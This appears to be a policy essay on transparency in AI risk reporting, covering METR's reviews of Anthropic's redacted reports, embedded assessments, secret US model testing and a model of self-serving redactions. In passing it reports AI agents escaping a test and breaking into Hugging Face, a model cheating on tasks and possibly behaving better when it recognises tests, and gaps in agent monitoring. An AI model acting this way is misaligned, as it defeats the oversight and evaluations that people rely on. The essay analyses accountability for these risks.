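Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning about risk than the law requires. It has also let METR read passages it withheld from the public and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified. METR's reviews give other readers some idea of what was redacted.

### What Anthropic promises

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It may redact the public version for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. California law allows redactions on similar grounds, but Anthropic's list is open-ended and counts "other confidential business information" as intellectual property. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims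 to justify each one briefly.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic expects employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, which is roughly the ability to double the pace of AI progress. The redactions must also be so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. GovAI, an AI governance research group, calls the first condition "a very high bar" in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a model is below that threshold, Anthropic does not have to show the redacted material to anyone outside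 the company, even if nobody could evaluate the report from the public version.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can also request a review. It gained this power in April 2026, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Reviewers under the policy see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and may publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information.

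### Five redactions in the sabotage report

METR's most detailed comments on redactions are about Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for its model Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026, two weeks before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting flaws in safety research. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible".

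To review this report, METR saw the five withheld passages and other private material that it used again when it reviewed the February Risk Report. In a pilot the year before, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the five redactions without disclosing their content. A footnote marks each one. Anthropic justified four of them as protecting intellectual property, but one of these passages contained none, although METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic justified the fifth by public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information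 in one passage with little downside.

METR's approval of these redactions is good evidence that they were reasonable, because METR criticised other parts of the report at length. But two of the five labels were at least slightly inaccurate, and a public reader could not have known this.

### Omissions that no footnote marked

Some of what METR learned came from private correspondence with Anthropic and had never been in the report, so there was no redaction to mark. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included this information, but it published several of these facts in its review.

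Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

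Another concerned Anthropic's automated search for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The search had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those tasks, which largely reassured METR.

Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. After seeing private information about how the company had changed the model's scale and training, METR thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, and METR rephrased this point to reveal less about the changes but made no other redactions.

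METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about sabotage but was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind it, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise some tests as artificial and behave better in them. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On its own tasks, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. METR was more confident in Anthropic's conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

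### The missing survey answer

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the rewritten policy later in February. METR reviewed the section on automated research and accepted its conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

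METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Three thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. But Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called the miscount a significant issue and suggested more accurate wording, which said that 15 participants rated the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

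The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as not believing it. METR pointed out that the answers to this question were compatible with any risk from 0 to 50%. Publishing the question would have shown readers this without helping an attacker.

An outside reader can miss things even with good access. In March, METR wrote in its sabotage review that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones. It discovered the error only when it re-examined the survey for the second review.

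METR published two versions of both reviews. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers. If METR had published only the updated review of the survey, the miscount would not have appeared in the main findings.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic described some specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents only in the unredacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report, according to a commentary on the personal blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It reportedly did so to keep them out of search engines and training data. This reason is plausible, because a model that learned of such a weakness could exploit it. But the redacted passage also describes a failing of Anthropic's, and only someone who has read it can judge how much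 of the detail was dangerous.

The Trust had not requested an external review of this report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and he urged it to do so next time. The report contains a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code. That is probably more than any outside reviewer could read, but Anthropic trained the model, and one question the report addresses is whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

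### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour, and METR published a separate report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms and limits of this investigation.

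The outside investigators could not query OpenAI's model or directly access its relevant infrastructure data. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clarify questions and address gaps in their drafts. The incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR's report describes these limits, along with its methods and evidence. METR found that a main motive of the agents was to understand the scorer, the program that marked their test. Charnock and colleagues connect this to o3, an older OpenAI model that became more inclined to seek reward as it was trained. If they are right, better containment could prevent another escape but would leave the underlying tendency in place.

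METR also told the public how significant the redactions in its report were. Readers have little reason to believe a company when it says that its own redactions hide nothing important. But the agreement with OpenAI let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, so the public could be sure of getting only that description.

Agreement between the two accounts is also weaker evidence than it would be if the investigators had collected their own data. METR could catch OpenAI misreading a log, but if a log was missing from what OpenAI provided, both reports would probably have the same gap.

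### Four levels of public reporting

The investigation at OpenAI was an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR had done the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of detail at which evaluators could publicly report such work.

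Suppose evaluators find that a company's monitors miss a fifth of what its agents do. At the lowest level of disclosure, the public isn't told about the assessment. At the next level, the evaluators name the company and give the assessment's purpose and dates, but not its findings. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security, because people may assume that a company that invited evaluators must have passed.

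In a summary report, the evaluators would state that monitoring has serious gaps, what access they had, how certain they are and what they recommend. In a detailed report, they would add how they measured the gaps, which kinds of activity the monitors missed and what they could not resolve. Another researcher would need the detailed report to check whether "a fifth" is a sound estimate, but that report would take longer to prepare and be more likely to expose a weakness to attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter.

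They would let the developer see a report before publication, correct errors and request redactions, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The permitted grounds for redaction resemble those proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He would let a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

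Amodei's rule would prevent the most obvious abuse, but a company could still justify many of the same redactions as "commercially sensitive". It might lose customers, for example, if they learned that its monitors miss a fifth of agent activity. The rule therefore depends on the evaluators' right to say publicly that a redaction matters. They could report that Anthropic had removed a figure on monitoring and that their conclusion depends on it, without giving the figure.

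Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings altogether as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. They accept that this might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But the companies with the worst results are the most likely to use the clause, and Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that developers can't block publication.

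METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR discloses that any of these companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability", though it was an improvement on earlier arrangements in which companies had to approve certain reports.

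Silent exits could mislead the public about how common serious problems are. For example, if evaluators assess ten companies and find serious problems at three, the true rate is 30%. If two of those three withdraw silently, the public sees eight results with one serious problem, a rate of 12.5%. If the evaluators must disclose the two withdrawals, readers can at least work out that the rate may be as high as 30%.

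### What to publish about internal use

Outsiders know least about the models that companies use for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a study for a workshop on AI governance research, proposes general summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. It leaves the final division of information between these audiences to developers and future research, but its suggestions are roughly as follows.

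| Subject | For the public | For regulators and trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on standard tests; a rough measure of the computing power used internally; how internal models relate to released ones, after a short delay | Exact figures for computing power; how the models are related, without the delay |
| Use | Types of task, such as coding or producing training data | Which steps of training the models work on, and how much freedom they have |
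| Safety measures | How the company trains models to behave well; a general account of its safeguards | How the monitors and other safeguards work in detail |
| Governance | How the company escalates problems and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees can use the models; details of audits |

The delay for information about related models is a sensible compromise, because that information loses most of its commercial value once a model is on sale. Withholding everything about how much freedom the models have is harder to justify, because a company could say that its agents typically work for hours without human direction and reveal very little about its methods. The study's list of useful disclosures includes how long agents work without human direction, with answers ranging from seconds to days.

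The study also suggests that outside reviewers could agree to keep a review confidential when a developer is reluctant to reveal poor governance. The developer might then be more open with them. But such an agreement would hide a finding because it is unfavourable, which Amodei's rule forbids. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep enough control to prevent this.

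For companies that will disclose only a little, the study prioritises four questions: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The study concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers. It argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a record that others can compare with later events. This argument is optimistic, since a misleading answer about a model that never leaves the company may not be contradicted for years, if ever.

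### How independent an invited reader can be

METR's judgments appear to be its own. It found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate and corrected the company's account of its survey. It published both criticisms, which it probably would not have done if it had been writing to please Anthropic.

METR's access was much less independent, because Anthropic chose which documents to share and how to answer METR's questions. For example, METR found no reason to think the company had pressed the five survey participants to change their answers, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore good evidence only about the material METR saw.

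Anthropic could also veto the publication of METR's 2026 reviews. It still had this power over the May 2026 review, more than two months after it rewrote its policy to give formal external reviewers much more freedom. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not vetoes. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who may soften a criticism to get the rest published or to be invited back.

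The timing of a review can also bias the record. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. They recommend continuous assessment, in which evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work and the developer gives a reason for every refusal. Serious problems that the developer leaves unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to government.

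Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also promised evaluators access like an employee's. Either company could withdraw, whereas large developers in Illinois will have to undergo annual audits from 2028. But a developer would find it harder to quietly end a permanent, public arrangement than to stop inviting reviewers. Quietly restricting access would be harder still if the evaluators' quarterly reports listed every request the company had refused.

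## Classified testing and closed briefings in the United States

The US federal government reviews the most capable AI models under secret rules, whereas California and Illinois publish their rules on what developers may withhold. President Donald Trump ordered the reviews in June 2026, but by early December the seven-page framework for them had gone only to officials and a small group of companies. Congress has also heard about AI risks in closed sessions, and the public learned very little from what participants said afterwards.

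### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets.

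They had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and determine a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, but the order doesn't specify who answers. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking.

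The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. A developer could ask whether a new model was above the threshold and, if it was, give officials access for up to 30 days before anyone else received it. The model would then go to "trusted partners", such as banks and power companies, so that they could strengthen their defences before its public release. The developer and the government would choose these partners together. The order sets no minimum delay between the partners receiving the model and its public release.

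Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to them. The order doesn't require them to publish a summary or report to Congress. By contrast, intelligence agencies must justify any refusal to supply a tearline version of a secret report. Under the order, the NSA could find that a model is above the threshold and tell only the developer, without having to explain why it told no one else.

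Section 3 ends by providing that nothing in it authorises the government to require a licence or permit before a company releases a model. This applies only to section 3, and a later provision leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's suit to obtain the framework, the department sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend two of its most advanced models worldwide within ninety minutes. The directive relied on an export-control power that nobody had used on an AI model before. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

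A developer that remembers this episode may hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Whether that description is fair depends partly on what happens to a company that declines a review, which outsiders can't look up.

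### The framework since August

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmark and threshold were classified, but the framework was not. The official reportedly said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

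OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would also know the details. Smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the discussions. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the framework applies to certain models whose developers don't release their code. If that is right, open-source developers may have little to comply with, but they can't read the text to confirm it.

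Pressure to publish the framework grew in September, after reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the White House still hadn't released the text. More than two dozen organisations asked for it in a joint letter, described in Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that secrecy could entrench the most powerful AI companies, and they wanted Congress to see the framework too.

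Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages with nearly all of their contents redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies in a related cybersecurity programme, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

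Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House about the secret framework in early October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director answered Protect Democracy on behalf of four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, claiming that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

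The government supplied an index of the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's blog post *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes some of the entries, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July.

The government cited three exemptions for this document: Exemption 1, which covers classified information; Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps secret; and Exemption 5, which covers internal government communications such as drafts and legal advice. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework later, or the remark may have been careless. Exemption 5 seems a poor fit for a final document that the White House had already previewed to companies. A judge can read withheld records in private,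 so a court could resolve the contradiction without publishing the text.

There was still no sign of a public version in early December. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord. Afterwards the White House published several deadlines, including 31 December for the companies to hire an external auditor. The framework does not appear in CNA's summary of the announcement, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

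### The case for secrecy and its limits

The case for classifying the benchmark is strong. A cyber benchmark may test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and if some of those flaws are unpatched, publishing the tests would hand them to attackers. Even a list of the types of attack tested could show an adversary what the government can detect, and therefore which methods it might miss. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could also use published questions to train its model to fail the tests.

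The exact threshold is less sensitive than the tests, but there are still reasons to protect it. If it were public, a foreign government could learn how capable a model must be before American officials worry about it, and a company could build a model to score just below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also warns that malicious actors may target the details agencies collect about models and cyber threats, which is a good reason to limit how many people hold those details.

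These arguments are much weaker reasons for hiding the procedure. Protect Democracy accepts that the benchmark and threshold can stay secret, but it wants the government to release the text of the framework, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access. Officials could redact any sensitive passages, such as those on where the government keeps a model it is testing. Trump's order already publishes the main steps, so it is hard to believe that nothing in seven pages on the same subject is safe to release. A more plausible worry is that companies agreed to take part on the understanding that the terms would be confidential. If so, publication might drive some of them away, but that would be a commercial reason for secrecy rather than a security one.

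The secrecy has already affected a decision in Congress. In July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Protect Democracy believes the programme relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued, this protection was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and a senior official had acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. But the White House had not named the companies taking part or published their terms, and Protect Democracy says Congress had not seen the rules either, which left lawmakers to decide on the extension without knowing how the programme worked.

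Secrecy may also hamper safety work. OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks of it. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators now can't tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure, or whether companies' fixes conflict with undisclosed federal requirements. This argument applies less to the largest developers, who have seen the framework, than to evaluators and small companies, who may duplicate government tests or leave gaps they assume officials have covered.

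Some critics worry more about the long term. Michelle De Mooy, quoted in a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026), wrote that "a process built on White House discretion" could become the permanent structure of AI governance. The order has no expiry date and requires no review of how the scheme is working, so this could happen without a further decision.

Agencies can publish useful guidance in this area when they choose to. On 16 October, the NSA, CISA and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that these include routing an agent's network access through a monitored gateway and red-teaming the monitors themselves. The last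 is to share details of incidents with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. An attacker could learn from this advice which defences to expect, but the agencies evidently thought it worth publishing.

The UK government tests models privately but still publishes some results. The AI Security Institute chooses what to include in its trends report, but the report gives the British public a government account of how capabilities are changing. The lack of similar public reporting in the United States predates Trump's order. Under earlier agreements, NIST received models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Conner also asks whether the new framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could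 lose early access to American models, and the public could lose some of the government evidence it now gets.

### Closed briefings in Congress

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified sessions for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Anews, citing Axios, described these as among the first briefings the two companies had given lawmakers on the cyber threats from their new models. At the time, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from general release because it feared the damage the model could do by exploiting security flaws. OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in stages to different groups of users.

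A committee aide later called the sessions "proactive engagement with these companies on recent frontier model developments" and said they focused on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The sessions also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, spoke of "productive partnerships" between industry and government.

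The public could not assess the risk from these remarks. The aide named the subject, but neither he nor Garbarino gave a finding, a number or a degree of confidence. Both statements would have fit whether the companies had reported a mild concern or an emergency.

The staff in the room learned more, but they also had limited means of checking what they were told. The companies were describing their own products, and each had something to gain from how staff saw the danger. A developer may have reasons to emphasise a risk as well as the usual reasons to play it down. A model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive, and a warning can help to justify rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Staff could question the companies, but they would have needed their own technical experts or results from government tests to detect whether a risk was being overstated or understated.

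Another briefing around the same time covered jailbroken models, which have been altered to get past their safeguards. Members watched demonstrations of how such models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger said that what he had seen, "with just a short amount of time typing in questions, is very scary". He called for guardrails and for Congress to work with industry.

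The public learns a little more from Pfluger's remark than from the aide's, namely that a user without much time could get alarming answers. But it doesn't learn which models the demonstrators used, whether the answers were correct, or whether an internet search would have produced the same information. The demonstrators could have published the models' names, the number of attempts and an expert's rating of the answers without giving anyone instructions. Pfluger's alarm was probably sincere, but a demonstration can frighten people without showing that a model adds much to the danger.

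Officials sometimes announce a conclusion directly, with a similar result. After the meeting on 3 December, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This would be true if there were no threat, if the discoveries already endangered a few important systems, or if they would endanger most systems in two years. Banks, messaging services and governments all use cryptography to protect data, and a bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption would need to know which of these the government meant. Officials could add a rough date and the kinds of system affected without describing a method of attack.

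### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government reviews of the most powerful models mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release, and again before deploying it after a substantial change. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities, as under Trump's order, and whether it could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

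The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once for 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. When he announced the bill in September, Gottheimer said the aim was to deploy AI safely "with warning signs flashing red", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

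The bill would give officials much more information, but neither news report mentions any duty to publish the NSA's findings or a summary of them. Suppose the agency found that a model could help novices make a nerve agent, and recommended stronger filters. The developer could add the filters and release the model on time, and the public might never learn about the problem. If the developer instead released the model because the NSA had run out of time, customers would also want to know that the review was unfinished.

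The rules would probably become public because the Commerce Department would set them by regulation. US agencies normally publish regulations, usually after inviting comments on a draft. Companies outside the current discussions could then read the procedure and object to it. This would end the least defensible part of the current secrecy, though the test results would stay restricted.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about tests that use classified knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons. But a government review could give developers less reason to pay for outside tests, whose results are easier to publish. The bill would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress if this one did not pass it before January.

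### Oversight after the 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Members of the minority can write to the White House, as Democrats did in October, but they normally can't compel an answer, whereas committee chairs can issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs and other lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies, government technology and the White House's ties with industry. Democrats have also indicated that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

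It is unclear which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. If several committees share the subject, a company could brief one on a model's cyber capabilities and another on its biological capabilities, and neither would see the whole assessment.

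Committee chairs can also publish government records. In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Reporters and other lawmakers could then use exact figures instead of relying on the department's description. A chair who obtained the AI framework might publish it too, but that would be much harder if the government maintains that the text is classified. The committee might then read it in a secure room and tell the public only that it was satisfied or concerned.

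Some members of Congress want to respond more quickly to incidents. When an AI system fails, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community what caused the failure, and then inform Congress. This could get members an explanation within days, but private contacts choose what to pass on, and the caucus hasn't promised to publish what it learns.

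Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so California's and Illinois's rules on marking and justifying redactions could remain in force where they are stricter than the federal rules. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

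## How to tell a protective redaction from a self-serving one

Readers can tell from a marked redaction that a passage is missing, but not whether it was dangerous or only embarrassing. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does and chooses what to disclose. Their models show when silence is a sign of bad news, and how a little legitimate secrecy can make a lot of self-serving secrecy hard to detect.

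### Why silence can give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't look inside, but the seller isn't allowed to lie, and anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty. Buyers always assume the worst quality that fits the promise, so the seller might as well give the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

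If publication never did harm, the same reasoning would apply to AI risk findings. A developer with a mediocre result would publish it to avoid looking like one with a terrible result, and soon only developers with terrible results would stay silent. A law against lying would then be enough without a duty to disclose.

Grossman's argument applies only to statements that people can easily check later, such as the weight of a diamond, and not to a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A model's score on a named test is similar to the diamond's weight, while "our safeguards are strong" is closer to the doctor's claim.

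Readers must also know that something is missing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman would withhold a fact only if it was very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. But this works only if the buyer can detect any withholding, which Milgrom compares to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". A reader of a risk summary can't detect that a test has been left out if the developer hasn't marked the gap.

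Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer scores a model's safety on 20 tests, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, and its summary has room for five scores. The best five will average about 86, although all 20 average about 50. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were 20 tests. The number of tests is almost never dangerous to publish, so a developer has little excuse for omitting it.

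### How legitimate secrecy hides bad news

Managers often keep quiet about their firms even when disclosure would do no commercial harm. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why. In the better-known one, investors can't be sure that a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none. AI developers can similarly pass off a self-serving redaction as a protective one, because readers know that some redactions are needed to contain information hazards.

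A simple model shows how well protective redactions can hide self-serving ones. Suppose half of a developer's findings are favourable to it and half are unfavourable. A share h of each half would be hazardous to publish, and every developer redacts those findings. An honest developer redacts nothing else, but a self-serving one also redacts the rest of the unfavourable findings. Readers can see each redaction but not the reason for it.

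If there are 100 findings and h is 0.2, the self-serving developer redacts all 50 unfavourable findings and the 10 favourable ones that are hazardous. Bad news is therefore behind 50 of its 60 redactions, or 83%. For any h, the developer redacts ½ + h/2 of its findings, and the probability that a redaction hides bad news is

½ ÷ (½ + h/2) = 1/(1 + h).

| Hazardous share, h | Self-serving developer: redactions that hide bad news | Self-serving developer: redactions with no safety reason | Self-serving developer: findings redacted | Honest developer: findings redacted |
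|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 67% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 50% |

At h = 0, this is Grossman's result, and redaction achieves nothing because readers correctly infer that it hides bad news. At h = 0.5, a reader who sees a redaction should still suspect bad news, but will be wrong a third of the time.

An honest developer's redactions hide bad news half the time, the same rate as in its findings overall, so they should not change a reader's view. But readers usually don't know which kind of developer made a redaction. At h = 0.2, a reader who thinks the two kinds equally likely should put the chance of bad news behind a redaction at 75%. This is closer to the self-serving developer's 83% than to the honest developer's 50% because the self-serving developer makes three times as many redactions. Readers will therefore suspect honest developers'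 redactions because of how others behave, which gives honest developers a reason to want outside checks.

The result depends on the assumption that half of all findings are unfavourable. If only a tenth are, and h is still 0.2, 36% of a self-serving developer's redactions hide bad news.

In AI, unfavourable findings are probably hazardous more often than favourable ones. A test in which a model helped someone make a pathogen will usually contain more dangerous detail than one in which it failed. Suppose 30% of unfavourable findings and 10% of favourable ones are hazardous. Then 75% of an honest developer's redactions would cover bad news, compared with 91% of a self-serving developer's. Readers could reasonably expect most redactions to cover bad news, but this would not prove that the developer was dishonest.

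Findings also vary in how bad they are, and a calculating developer wouldn't hide all the unfavourable ones. Suppose every risk score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and readers assume that a redacted finding has the average score of everything the developer redacts. The developer then gains by hiding a finding only if its score is above that average. Writing the cut-off as t, a fraction of the scale, the average works out when

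(1 − h)(1 − t)² = 2h(t − ½).

The left side reflects the bad findings that the developer chooses to hide, which raise the average, and the right side reflects the hazardous findings, which lower it. At h = 0.2 the cut-off is about 69, so readers treat every redaction as a 69 even if the true score is 98. At h = 0.05, when only one finding in 20 is hazardous, the cut-off is about 82, and the developer can still hide the worst 18% of its results among the hazardous ones.

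### What readers can check for themselves

In the first example, the honest developer redacted 20 findings and the self-serving one redacted 60. Outsiders rarely know what share of findings is hazardous, but they can compare redaction rates among companies that run similar tests. A company that redacts three times as much as its rivals should explain why, although the company with the most capable model may have more dangerous results.

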